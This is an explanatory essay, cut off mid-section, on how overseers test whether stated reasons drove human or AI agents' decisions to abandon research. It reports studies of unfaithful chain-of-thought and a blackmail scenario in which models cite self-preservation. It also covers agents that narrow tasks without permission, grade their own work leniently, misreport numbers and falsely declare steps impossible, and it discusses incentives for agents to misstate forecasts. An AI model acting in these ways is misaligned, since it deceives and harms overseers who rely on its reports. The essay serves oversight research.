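The easiest check is to ask the researchers what drove their decision, but people are often wrong about this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

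The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to swing one cord like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help them solve the problem. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played a role.

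Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their choices from general ideas about plausible causes, rather than observing them directly. These inferences are right when the real cause happens to be plausible and easy to notice. A failed experiment is a very plausible reason for dropping a line of research, so a researcher is likely to name it whether or not it mattered. The plausibility of a reason is therefore weak evidence that it drove the decision.

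These studies show that such errors happen, but not how often. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Critics also objected to some of the statistics, and a reanalysis of one related study found signs that people had some access to the causes of their judgements.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, returned to the question using choice blindness, in which participants choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph. Many do not notice, and they explain why they prefer a face they had rejected. Some mention details that only the rejected face has, so those details cannot have caused the original choice.

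These participants were not lying. In their research review *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn argue that people fail to know themselves more often because much of the mind is inaccessible to them than because they suppress unwelcome thoughts. An overseer who finds that a stated reason did not drive a decision should not treat that alone as evidence of dishonesty.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

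AI agents usually leave a fuller record than people do, because many models write out a chain of thought before they act. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. It warns that written reasoning can persuade readers even when it isn't faithful.

In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies, including one by Chen and others (2025), in which models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1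 described a cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

How often a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. A spending warning is neither kind of hint, so an overseer cannot use either figure to estimate how often an agent would acknowledge that a warning made it stop. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give unfaithful accounts of their reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hint, though models trained to reason do so less often.

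Other evidence is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. If an observer is right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the explanation has produced 6 of the 20 possible points of improvement, or 30 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, this share ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models lack.

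However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled all five observer models. An overseer could find stated reasons helpful in most cases and still be badly wrong about the case that mattered.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data, so they found no sign of special self-knowledge. This is a reason not to assume that an agent knows best why it stopped, though it doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who tested mostly larger models and used explanations the models gave without special training.

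Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activations. An AI investigator using any of them predicted which edits would change the model's behaviour no better than one that only read the transcript. For now, an overseer cannot expect such a tool to reliably identify what drove a decision.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* points to research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. If so, the notes an agent makes while working out why a run failed should be a better guide to why it abandoned the work than the paragraph in its final report, which it writes after deciding. The overseer should ask for both and compare them.

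### Four tests of a stated reason

A stated reason implies that the decision depended on it. The overseer can test this in four ways. Three need only records or a conversation, and the fourth requires repeating the decision under changed conditions.

The overseer should first check whether the decision came before the evidence. The logs may show when the researcher first acted as if the line were closed, such as by deleting its data, drafting a negative conclusion or giving its remaining computing time to another idea. An experiment that finished after that moment cannot have caused the decision. The decision may still be right, because the researcher may have had good earlier grounds and run the experiment to confirm them. The overseer then needs to examine those grounds.

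With an AI agent, the decision can also come before any visible action. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and others showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The overseer can find out when an agent settled by cutting off its reasoning at several points and making it choose immediately. If it chooses to abandon the line of research before it has seen the null result, it didn't need that result to make the decision.

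Next, the overseer can check whether the stated reason would also have ruled out lines that the team kept. Suppose a team drops one method because it gained less than 1 point over three seeds, but keeps another that gained 0.4 points over three seeds. The size of the gain cannot be the whole reason. The team may answer that the second method needs a tenth as much compute, and the overseer can then check this fuller reason against the team's other lines.

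Mayne and colleagues give an example of a stated principle that fails this test. They presented GPT-5.2 with a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The third test is to rebut the reason and see whether the team reopens the line. If the team instead gives a new reason that no earlier record mentions, the first one was probably not decisive. But a decision can have several honest reasons, as Lilly's may have had, and the team may have just left the second one out. The overseer can reduce this ambiguity by asking the team beforehand to list every reason and mark those that would have been enough alone.

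An AI agent may also reopen a line of research only because it infers that the overseer wants it to. To check, the overseer can give some copies of the agent a sound rebuttal of the stated reason and give others an unsound one. If the agent relied on that reason and understood it, the copies given the sound rebuttal should reopen the line far more often.

The last test is to remove the stated reason and see whether the decision to abandon the research stays the same. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a similar test of a model's written reasoning. The test changes the factors the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies.

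### Rerunning the decision

With an AI agent, the overseer can run the last test as an experiment. Each run starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's files, working text and remaining budget from shortly before the decision. Suppose the agent abandoned a method and gave a null result as its reason. The overseer starts 20 runs from the checkpoint with nothing changed, 20 with the null result removed, and 20 with the null result in place but a larger budget. A run ends when the agent either drops the method or starts another experiment on it, so the overseer doesn't have to run the rest of the research.

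| Condition | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| Null result present, original budget | 18 of 20 |
| Null result removed, original budget | 17 of 20 |
| Null result present, larger budget | 6 of 20 |

Removing the stated reason, the null result, lowered the share of runs that stopped from 90 to 85 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval extends from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 17, so the experiment shows only that the null result did not have a large effect. Increasing the budget lowered the share from 90 to 30 percent, with an interval from a fall of 30 points to a fall of 77, so the budget influenced the decision. The overseer would need about 62 runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 70 percent.

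The null result might still matter when money is not short. The overseer can test this with a fourth group of runs that has the larger budget and no null result. If only 1 of those 20 runs stopped, compared with 6 when the null result was present, the null result was probably a second cause that the shortage had hidden. The fourth group also helps if the null result and the shortage would each have been enough alone. In that case, removing just one would leave almost every run stopping, and without the fourth group the overseer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

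To remove the stated reason, the overseer has to change the evidence behind it, for example by replacing the experiment that gave a null result with one that crashed before producing a score. If the overseer deletes only the sentence in which the agent gives its reason, the agent can read the null result again and write the same sentence. Replacing the experiment with a successful one would test something else, since almost any agent continues with a method that appears to work.

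An edit can also change an agent's behaviour just by disturbing the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that interrupting the format of a model's reasoning changed its decisions, which made them look more dependent on the reasoning than they were. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler showed a much weaker dependence. To control for this effect, the overseer can make a similar edit to an irrelevant experiment in the otherwise unchanged group.

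In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested a stated reason by rerunning the model. In their scenario, a model that faces replacement finds compromising information about an employee and can use it for blackmail. Some models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" before blackmailing the employee. Macar and colleagues restarted the model 100 times from each sentence in its reasoning.

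Models often brought a removed idea back, so the researchers repeated the removal until the idea stopped returning. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals, and their absence made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that formed a plan had more effect. The stated motive of self-preservation apparently did little to cause the blackmail, although a reader of the transcript would naturally have blamed it. The study covered four open-weight models in an artificial scenario, so it does not show how often a stated reason has little effect on a decision in research.

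Macar and colleagues also found that sentences they wrote themselves had much weaker effects than alternatives the model generated. An overseer who inserts a clumsy note such as "the null result may be wrong" could therefore see no effect, even if the null result did influence the decision.

The checkpoint has to come before the agent is close to a decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes inserting text that pointed to a model's second choice of action. The insertion always switched the decision when the model gave its first choice a probability below 0.7, but in only 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. If the run is restarted too late, even a reason that shaped the decision may appear to have little effect.

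An early checkpoint matters just as much for drivers that the agent never mentions. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model reasoning that it had written earlier under the influence of a hint, but left out the hint. The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Likewise, if an agent receives a spending warning in its tenth hour and the overseer removes it only in the thirtieth, the twenty hours of cautious reasoning written in between remain. The rerun should start before the suspected driver first appears.

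Karvonen and colleagues show that such experiments can be cheap for single responses, with a full investigation costing $1 to $2. They built an automated investigator that edits a prompt, collects 30 responses and measures how often a behaviour occurs. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They counted a factor as a cause if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not a cause if it changed the rate by at most 15. By that rule, the larger budget counts as a cause in the example and the null result does not.

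Reruns of a research agent cost more because each one may last an hour or longer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of their agents at about $4 an hour. At that rate, 60 one-hour runs would cost $240, which is little compared with the cost of a large project but too much to spend on every small idea an agent drops.

Nobody can restart a human team from a checkpoint. The overseer can offer the team more money and see whether it resumes work, but this gives only one observation, and the team already knows what it decided. The other three tests are more useful for human teams.

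### Stopping short without a deadline

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that contains the largest set of such decisions by AI agents. Scientists, almost all connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. They also helped set the conditions each follow-up had to meet, which the agents could read in advance. Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups, and none of the 135 submissions was valid. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper did not match its code or the reported numbers contradicted the evidence.

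Missing a single condition made a submission invalid. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, met about 84 percent of the individual conditions on required files and scientific success. Even when Lee and colleagues required only 90 percent of the conditions in a category, its papers met the scientists' standard for success in only 27 percent of cases.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 64 randomly chosen runs. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but recorded the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it. They call this insufficient backtracking. In 21 runs, the agent narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. Some runs showed both problems. In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent was too lenient when checking its own work.

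One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to develop a better way of describing atoms for simulations of metals. Its method beat the older one on one split of the data but did worse when fitted to the full data set and on all three other metals. It also missed its target for learning from less data. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these failures and wrote the paper around them. The negative results may be sound, but Lee and colleagues object to the agent's decision to stop pursuing an objective that the scientist had set.

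The agents had no time limit, so an actual deadline cannot explain why they stopped. When one ended its session, the researchers restarted it up to five times and asked it to review its work. GPT-5.6 Sol still finished in a median of 2.9 hours. The agents may have learned in training to value a finished report, or lost track of instructions in runs with thousands of steps. They may also have judged, perhaps correctly, that further attempts would fail. The audit describes what the agents did but does not show which of these explanations apply.

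It can be difficult to tell whether the stated reason drove a decision, as one published log shows. An agent running Opus 4.8 had to test a quantum simulation method on four benchmarks with two hardware layouts each. It skipped two of these eight runs, arguing that the results would be identical to ones it already had. It had confirmed this on the other two benchmarks, so the argument may well be right. But it also noted that the skipped runs were among the most resource-intensive. Either reason could have been enough on its own, or the agent might have looked for an equivalence only because of the resources the runs needed. Restarting the agent with a note that the runs need few resources would help distinguish these possibilities.

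More time alone might not have helped. Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on different problems and found that longer runs did not score better. But agents probably spent longer on harder problems, so this comparison does not show what would happen if an agent had to continue after it wanted to stop. An overseer would need a rerun to find that out.

### Checking stated reasons against genetic evidence

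An overseer who cannot rerun decisions may still find a pattern in a large collection of them. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 28,561 clinical trials that had stopped early. The organisers of each trial had entered a reason in a public registry, and the researchers trained a language model to sort these reasons into categories. The most common reason, given for about 37 percent of the trials, was that too few patients had enrolled. Only 7.6 percent had reportedly stopped because the treatment seemed not to work or the trial seemed futile.

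Razuvayevskaya and colleagues compared the reasons given for stopping trials with genetic evidence that the organisers had not cited. Most drugs act on a particular protein. If people with an unusual version of the gene for that protein are more likely to have the disease, the drug has a better chance of working. Trials that stopped because the drug failed should therefore have had this genetic support less often than other trials, and their odds of having it were 39 percent lower.

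Trials that stopped because of slow enrolment also had weaker genetic support, as did trials that stopped for business or administrative reasons. Slow enrolment should have no connection with genetic support if it has nothing to do with whether the drug works. Trials that stopped because of COVID-19 had normal genetic support. The pandemic interrupted good and bad ideas alike, so these trials serve as a control, and their result makes it less likely that every stopped trial would look weak in this comparison.

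Razuvayevskaya and colleagues infer that the organisers of some of these trials had lost confidence in the treatment, whatever reason they entered. That is plausible, but another explanation also fits the data. Doctors may be less willing to send patients to a trial with a weak scientific basis, in which case slow enrolment would be the real reason the trial stopped. The comparison also applies only to groups of trials, so nobody can use it to decide whether the organisers of a particular trial gave the real reason.

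A laboratory with records of many abandoned lines could run a similar check. Before work begins, independent researchers would rate how likely each idea is to succeed and keep their ratings from the team. If lines that stopped "for lack of computing" had lower ratings than lines that continued, lost confidence may have contributed to the decisions to stop. Lines interrupted by an event unrelated to their quality, such as a fire in the computer room, could serve as the control.

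### Why the driver matters if the claim is true

A team's motive for dropping a method is irrelevant when the overseer can independently establish the claim the team gives as its reason, and that claim is enough to justify stopping. If the method cannot work, the team was right to drop it, even if it did so because everyone was tired. A certificate of infeasibility is just as good if the team looked for it only after deciding to stop.

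When a claim has no certificate, as most don't, the motive affects how much the evidence is worth. Suppose a method works, but each of ten independent tests has a 20 percent chance of wrongly showing that it fails. A team that chooses one test in advance has a 20 percent chance of reporting a failure. A team that already wants to stop could run all ten and report only one that failed, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Both teams' reports would accurately describe one failed test. If the logs show that the decision came first, the overseer should ask for the results of every test the team ran.

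The actual reason for stopping also matters when the stated reason is true but too narrow to justify stopping, as with the six TabPFN statistics. If the agent stopped because it had to deliver a paper, its decision reflects the terms of the task and is little evidence against trying a seventh statistic.

Knowing what drove one decision also helps the overseer predict others. Suppose reruns show that an agent drops ideas when its budget runs low, regardless of what its last experiment found. The overseer then has reason to doubt the other lines of research the agent abandoned near the end of its budget, including those whose stated reasons nobody has examined.

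## Choosing how much to check and acting on the result

Checking every idea that an agent dropped near the end of its budget could take more effort than the ideas are worth, so the overseer has to choose which ones to check. A check is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision to drop the idea and the benefit of that change would outweigh the effort of checking.

### What a check is worth

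Suppose a line of research is worth 100 units if it works and continuing it takes 15 units. Three tests have failed. Before the tests, there was a 30 percent chance that the team's shared code contained a bug that makes every test fail. Using the calculation for several failures with one cause, the line now has an 11.6 percent chance of working. Continuing would return 11.6 units on average, which is less than the 15 it takes, so stopping looks right.

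That average combines two different situations. Three failures were certain with the bug and had a probability of 0.7024 without it, so the chance that the bug exists has risen to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7024), or 38 percent. If the bug exists, the failures are not evidence about the method, which still has its original 0.3 chance of working. Continuing would then gain 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15, assuming that the 15 subtracted includes the repair. If there is no bug, the method's chance of working is only 0.003 and the team should stop. Finding out whether the bug exists lets the team gain 15 in 38 percent of cases and lose nothing in the others, so it is worth about 5.7. A check that costs 1 is therefore worth doing, even though the best decision without it is to stop.

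In general, let *V* be the value of a line that works, *c* the cost of continuing and *p* the current chance of success. If a check gives result *r* with probability P(*r*), and the chance of success is then *p*ᵣ, the check is worth

Σ P(*r*) · max(0, *p*ᵣ*V* − *c*) − max(0, *pV* − *c*).

The zeros occur because the team can always stop. Imperfect checks are worth less. A positive control that passes one time in five when the bug is present would expose the bug in 30 percent of all cases and is worth about 4.5. A control that always catches the bug but also fails one time in ten when there is no bug is worth about 4.8, because its false alarms lead the team to continue some hopeless lines.

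*Value of Information* (2017), a paper on planning research, describes the expected value of perfect information, which is the average gain from learning the truth for certain. No study can be worth more than that. In the example, certainty would let the team continue only if the line works, which is worth 0.116 × (100 − 15), or about 9.9. The overseer can therefore reject without further analysis any set of checks that costs more.

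### Which stops need no check

If the line were worth 50 or less, there would be no point in looking for a bug, because even a confirmed one would not make the line worth continuing. If the team had already ruled out a bug, certainty about the line would be worth only 0.3, too little to justify the check. If the team stopped because of a certificate of infeasibility, the overseer only needs to verify the certificate and confirm that it matches the problem. And if testing the line properly takes no more effort than investigating the reason, the overseer should have someone test the line.

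The inputs are guesses, so the overseer should vary them. If the prior chance of a bug were 5 percent instead of 30 percent, the check would be worth about 1.05, barely enough to justify running it. The value of the line of research should include what people outside the laboratory would lose, and they would lose more if the team plans to publish its negative claim.

It helps to know how often an agent's claims of impossibility are wrong. Sun, Deng and colleagues measured this in *Skeptic* (2026) for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model that wrote programs for simulated robots. In each pass through 60 tasks, the model declared a necessary step impossible on an average of 21 tasks and was wrong on 19.5 of them. In one case, the gripper closed on air, the software reported that it had closed, and the model concluded that a drawer was mechanically blocked.

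A check that took little extra work prevented many of these mistakes. Sun and colleagues gave the model a log of what each action had physically done, built from sensor readings that the simulation already produced. The log and a stricter rule for storing lessons together reduced the false claims to 8.5. But the original error rate of 93 percent should not be applied to open research, because almost any claim of impossibility about these 60 tasks was bound to be false. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 98.6 percent of attempts on a set of 80 tasks that included them.

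### Four verdicts

After the checks, the overseer should give a verdict on the claim and then decide separately what to do about the line.

| Verdict | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The claim survived checks that would probably have exposed an error anywhere in its scope | Others may rely on the claim within that scope |
| Supported at a narrower scope | The evidence covers fewer methods, tasks, scales or budgets than the claim | The team rewrites the claim, and the overseer asks whether the new version still justifies stopping |
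| Not established | The evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim | The overseer asks for the missing evidence if it is worth its cost, and nobody cites the claim as a finding |
| Refuted | A counterexample meets the agreed terms | The team withdraws the claim, and the overseer reconsiders this stop and any others that relied on it |

The TabPFN agent's claim about detectors that use the model's internals belongs in the second row, because its evidence covered six statistics. The rejection of the PSGD optimizers belongs in the third row, because DeepSeek V4 Pro never ran a full test.

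Whether to stop depends on more than the verdict on the claim. A team can still have good reason to stop after its claim is refuted, for instance if the method in the counterexample is too expensive to use. In the example, if nobody could check for the bug, the claim that "this method cannot work" would not be established, but stopping would still be right because 11.6 is less than 15.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond fabrication* that overseers can go badly wrong by treating "not established" as "false". They built a program that tries to trace each number in an agent's paper to the experiment it describes, and ran it on submissions to the benchmark *Into the Unknown*. The program certifies a number only if a result file contains it under a label that fits the paper's wording, and if slightly altered numbers do not fit equally well.

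Human annotators agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certificates. But the program certified only about 23 percent of the numbers, and annotators could trace most of the rest too: 19 of 31 in the papers held back for the final test, and 61 of 95 in the papers used during development. Some numbers went uncertified only because they shared a sentence with several others, which made the match less clear.

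About 69 percent of all the numbers in the held-back papers were traceable. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 57 percent of the uncertified numbers were traceable, so a missing certificate was only weak evidence against a number. The same reasoning applies to any check that often misses true claims, whether it tests numbers or reasons for abandoning research.

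When a number is in doubt, the most useful thing to ask for is the run that produced it. Of the 53 numbers that the annotators found unsupported, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A team could make the same mistake in a report on a failed method, for instance by quoting the baseline's score as the new method's.

### Writing a reopening condition

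A reopening condition is a recorded change in circumstances that would make an abandoned line worth testing again. Suppose a team gives a method a 10 percent chance of producing an improvement worth $100,000, but the eight runs needed to find out would cost $15,000. The test breaks even at $10,000, so the team could write:

> Reopen when the eight planned runs would cost less than $10,000 in total. The computing manager compares rental prices on the first working day of each quarter. Start from the saved configuration and run the positive control first.

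A useless version would be:

> Revisit if computing gets cheaper or the method starts to look more promising.

Computing usually gets cheaper, so the first part could come true within months, even if computing still costs too much to break even. The second part is too vague to test, and nobody is assigned to check.

The condition for resuming the work should match the actual reason the team stopped. If the team stopped because two engineers left, a fall in computing prices is irrelevant. If it stopped because the approach failed for an identified reason, the condition can be a variant that avoids that problem. A negative result from one training recipe may deserve a retest after the recipe changes, as Prime Intellect's stronger agents found.

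The robot experiments used a simple automatic rule of this kind. After attempting every task, the system retried those with a success rate below 80 percent, using the library of skills it had built by then. Under the original rules, about seven tasks per campaign reached 80 percent on the second attempt. When lessons could enter the library only from programs that had succeeded in at least 8 of 15 trial scenes, 18 of 32 retried tasks reached 80 percent. On eight tasks, the model had declared a step impossible the first time. A second attempt is more likely to succeed if the agent has learned something useful since the first.

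### Reopening lines at random

Reopening conditions cover only the changes that somebody thought to watch for. The overseer cannot use them to measure how often the team stops too early, because the lines they reopen are not typical and nobody learns how the others would have turned out (the selective labels problem). To estimate this false-stop rate, the overseer can pick stopped lines at random and have someone pursue each one on a budget that would have been acceptable when it was stopped.

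If 3 of 20 reopened lines work, the estimated false-stop rate is 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 38 percent. This rules out a team that is almost always wrong to stop, but it doesn't distinguish a careful team from a fairly careless one. With 15 successes in 100 lines, the interval would be about 9 to 24 percent. Even if none of the 20 had worked, the true rate could still be as high as 17 percent.

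Most of the effort in random reopening goes to lines that really are poor. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same drawback in decision markets, which forecast the results of possible decisions. The decision maker must sometimes choose an option that the forecasts rate as worse. At 15 units per line, reopening 20 lines takes 300 units, which three successes worth 100 units each would exactly cover. If the true success rate were 3 percent, the overseer would lose about 240 units on average, and at 38 percent, they would gain about 460.

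The overseer can check valuable lines more often without biasing the estimate, provided that every stopped line has some chance of selection. If large lines have a 20 percent chance and small ones a 5 percent chance, each large line in the sample represents 5 large stopped lines, and each small one represents 20 small ones. The overseer must weight each result by that number when calculating the success rate.

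If reopened lines of research get only a half-hearted attempt, the estimated share that could work will be too low. Suppose a line that could work has only a 50 percent chance of succeeding with the effort it gets. An observed success rate of 15 percent then implies that about 30 percent of the lines could work. Sun and colleagues found a far larger gap on seven tasks that their model had failed completely. They removed or rewrote the claims of impossibility in its library and told it to try three distinct strategies, but it succeeded in only 9 of 350 trials. When they gave it strategies and code sketches that Claude Opus 5.5 had prepared for the same tasks, it succeeded in 342 of 350.

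An overseer who had reopened those tasks with the same model would have concluded that nearly all the stops were right. A different team or a stronger model is therefore a better choice, and the overseer can use planted cases to measure how often it succeeds on a workable line. Few real lines will come with strategies from someone who has already solved the problem, so even a good attempt will fail on some workable lines.

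Reopening a line much later can bias the estimate upwards. If a 2026 model can get a 2024 idea working in an afternoon, the idea is worth pursuing now, but the team may still have been right to stop when getting it working would have taken a year.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

An organisation that trains AI research agents may want to use the overseer's verdicts as a reward. If it penalises every negative claim that is not established, agents can avoid the penalty by making no negative claims, either dropping lines of research without giving a reason or continuing with hopeless ones. If it penalises only refuted claims, agents can write claims too vague to refute. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI scientists that are rewarded only for successes, and so get nothing for expensive negative findings, may avoid risky ideas and do safe, incremental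 work.

Rewards can strongly affect whether a model quits. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Without special instructions, models almost never reported that they could not solve a puzzle. Training usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores no worse than quitting.

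Guan and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for quitting and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its average reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, so quitting is better whenever *p* is below one half. The models hardly ever quit, which gave them little chance to learn this, so the researchers also turned failed attempts into examples of quitting and trained on those. The share of unsolved problems on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of quitting fell from 65.5 to 7.0 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 78.6 to 1.0 percent for one with 14 billion.

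A slightly more generous reward would encourage models to quit too easily. If quitting earned 0.5, a setting that Guan and colleagues used for comparison, a model would do best to quit any puzzle it had less than a 75 percent chance of solving. Puzzles have known answers, so the trainers can see what the model gave up. In research, good and bad decisions to stop would earn the same reward unless someone investigated them. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that rewarding reports that a task cannot be solved can encourage false reports when honest work takes a lot of effort, so the developer has to check some of the reports.

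Another approach is to reward the agent for an accurate forecast, rather than for stopping or continuing. The agent states a probability *q* that the line would work if someone continued it. If someone does, the agent's penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the line works and *q*² if it doesn't. An agent that believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when it states its real belief.

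But the forecast also affects whether anyone continues the line, which gives the agent a reason to lie. Suppose the overseer continues lines with a stated probability above 0.15 and reopens one in ten of the others. If an agent believes the probability is 0.3 and says so, the line continues and the agent's expected penalty is 0.21. If it states 0.1 instead, its expected penalty is 0.25 if the line is reopened, but that happens only one time in ten, so its average penalty is 0.025.

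Dividing the penalty by the probability of observing the outcome fixes this. Multiplying the penalty on reopened lines by ten raises the loss from lying to 0.25, which makes honesty the better choice. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proves that this scaling works for markets in which experts forecast the results of several possible actions. It also proves that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts about every action unless each one has some chance of being chosen. An overseer who never reopens stopped lines therefore cannot use such a score to get honest forecasts about them.

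The squared penalty may be too small to discourage an exaggerated claim of impossibility. An agent that believes the probability is 0.116 adds only about 0.013 to its expected penalty by stating zero. With a logarithmic penalty, an agent that states probability *q* receives −ln *q* if the line works and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. Stating 0.001 would more than double the same agent's expected penalty, from 0.36 to 0.80, and stating exactly zero would make the penalty infinite if the line worked.

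This method has its own problems. If the overseer reopens one stopped line in a hundred, each outcome counts a hundred times, which makes the reward very noisy. The proofs by Chen, Kash and colleagues assume that forecasters have no other interest in the decision, but an agent that has learned to finish quickly has one. The scores also depend on how well people pursue the reopened lines. If people always make a feeble attempt, agents will learn to forecast failure, and their forecasts will look accurate.

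### Negative claims that nobody makes

Some evidence suggests that AI systems already propose too few negative claims. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, first posted in June 2026 as *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared hypotheses from 26 language models with those of human authors. The models received each paper's background and central puzzle, but not the authors' answer. The researchers counted hypotheses that predicted no effect where someone might expect one, such as that changing what people see on social media for six months will not alter their hostility to the other party.

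Human authors proposed such a hypothesis in 0.8 percent of papers, and nearly all the models did so in less than 0.4 percent. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Training on human approval could teach models to avoid negative ideas, but it isn't clear that this explains the difference, because models without that training did not consistently propose more of them. The authors also knew their preliminary results, which the models did not.

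The same study looked at 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that state a null effect or null result had been rising, but it fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Using a language model to polish older abstracts did not remove such statements, so polishing alone does not explain the fall. The data cannot show whether AI caused it in some other way.

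Models may rarely predict that an effect is absent and still be quick to conclude that it is after a few failed experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had expected their agents to exaggerate, but the agents began with marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results. An overseer who rewards negative claims so that models predict them more often could also make models even quicker to draw negative conclusions.

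Missing negative results also affect the agents that later read the literature. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true. In psychology, about 92 percent are presented as successful, and 36 percent of the findings in a well-known sample replicated, for a gap of 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. These figures probably overstate the gap, because they treat every failed replication as a false finding.

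Chauhan also argues that AI research systems widen the gap as they search the literature, summarise it and judge new ideas. Chauhan assumes that these steps amplify the gap by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.18. Nobody has measured those factors in a working system, so the total is an illustration of how small biases could compound, not an estimate of how much they do.

Chauhan's remedies include a database of null results for AI systems to use. Abandoned lines of research would be a natural source, but each entry would need to record the verdict and its scope as well as the reason for stopping. Otherwise, an agent could read "not established" as "impossible" and close a line that nobody has tested. In one of the robot campaigns, the coordinating agent closed three tasks because of another agent's conclusion about a similar task.

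## A full check of DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how language models arrive at their answers, announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method it had helped to develop. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in an informal post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The post describes its main experiment in enough detail for an outsider to check much of it, and other researchers have tested related claims.

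### What the team tested and decided

A language model represents each token of text as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that turns such a list *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *x* from *z*. One common form of training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where *x̂* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors, and the second pushes the entries of *z* towards zero. Researchers hope that each entry of *z*, called a latent, will stand for one recognisable concept, such as Arabic text. An SAE is trained without concept labels, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples of one chosen concept. The probe learns a weight for each activation and a constant *b*, then calculates *w* · *x* + *b*. A high total means the concept is probably present.

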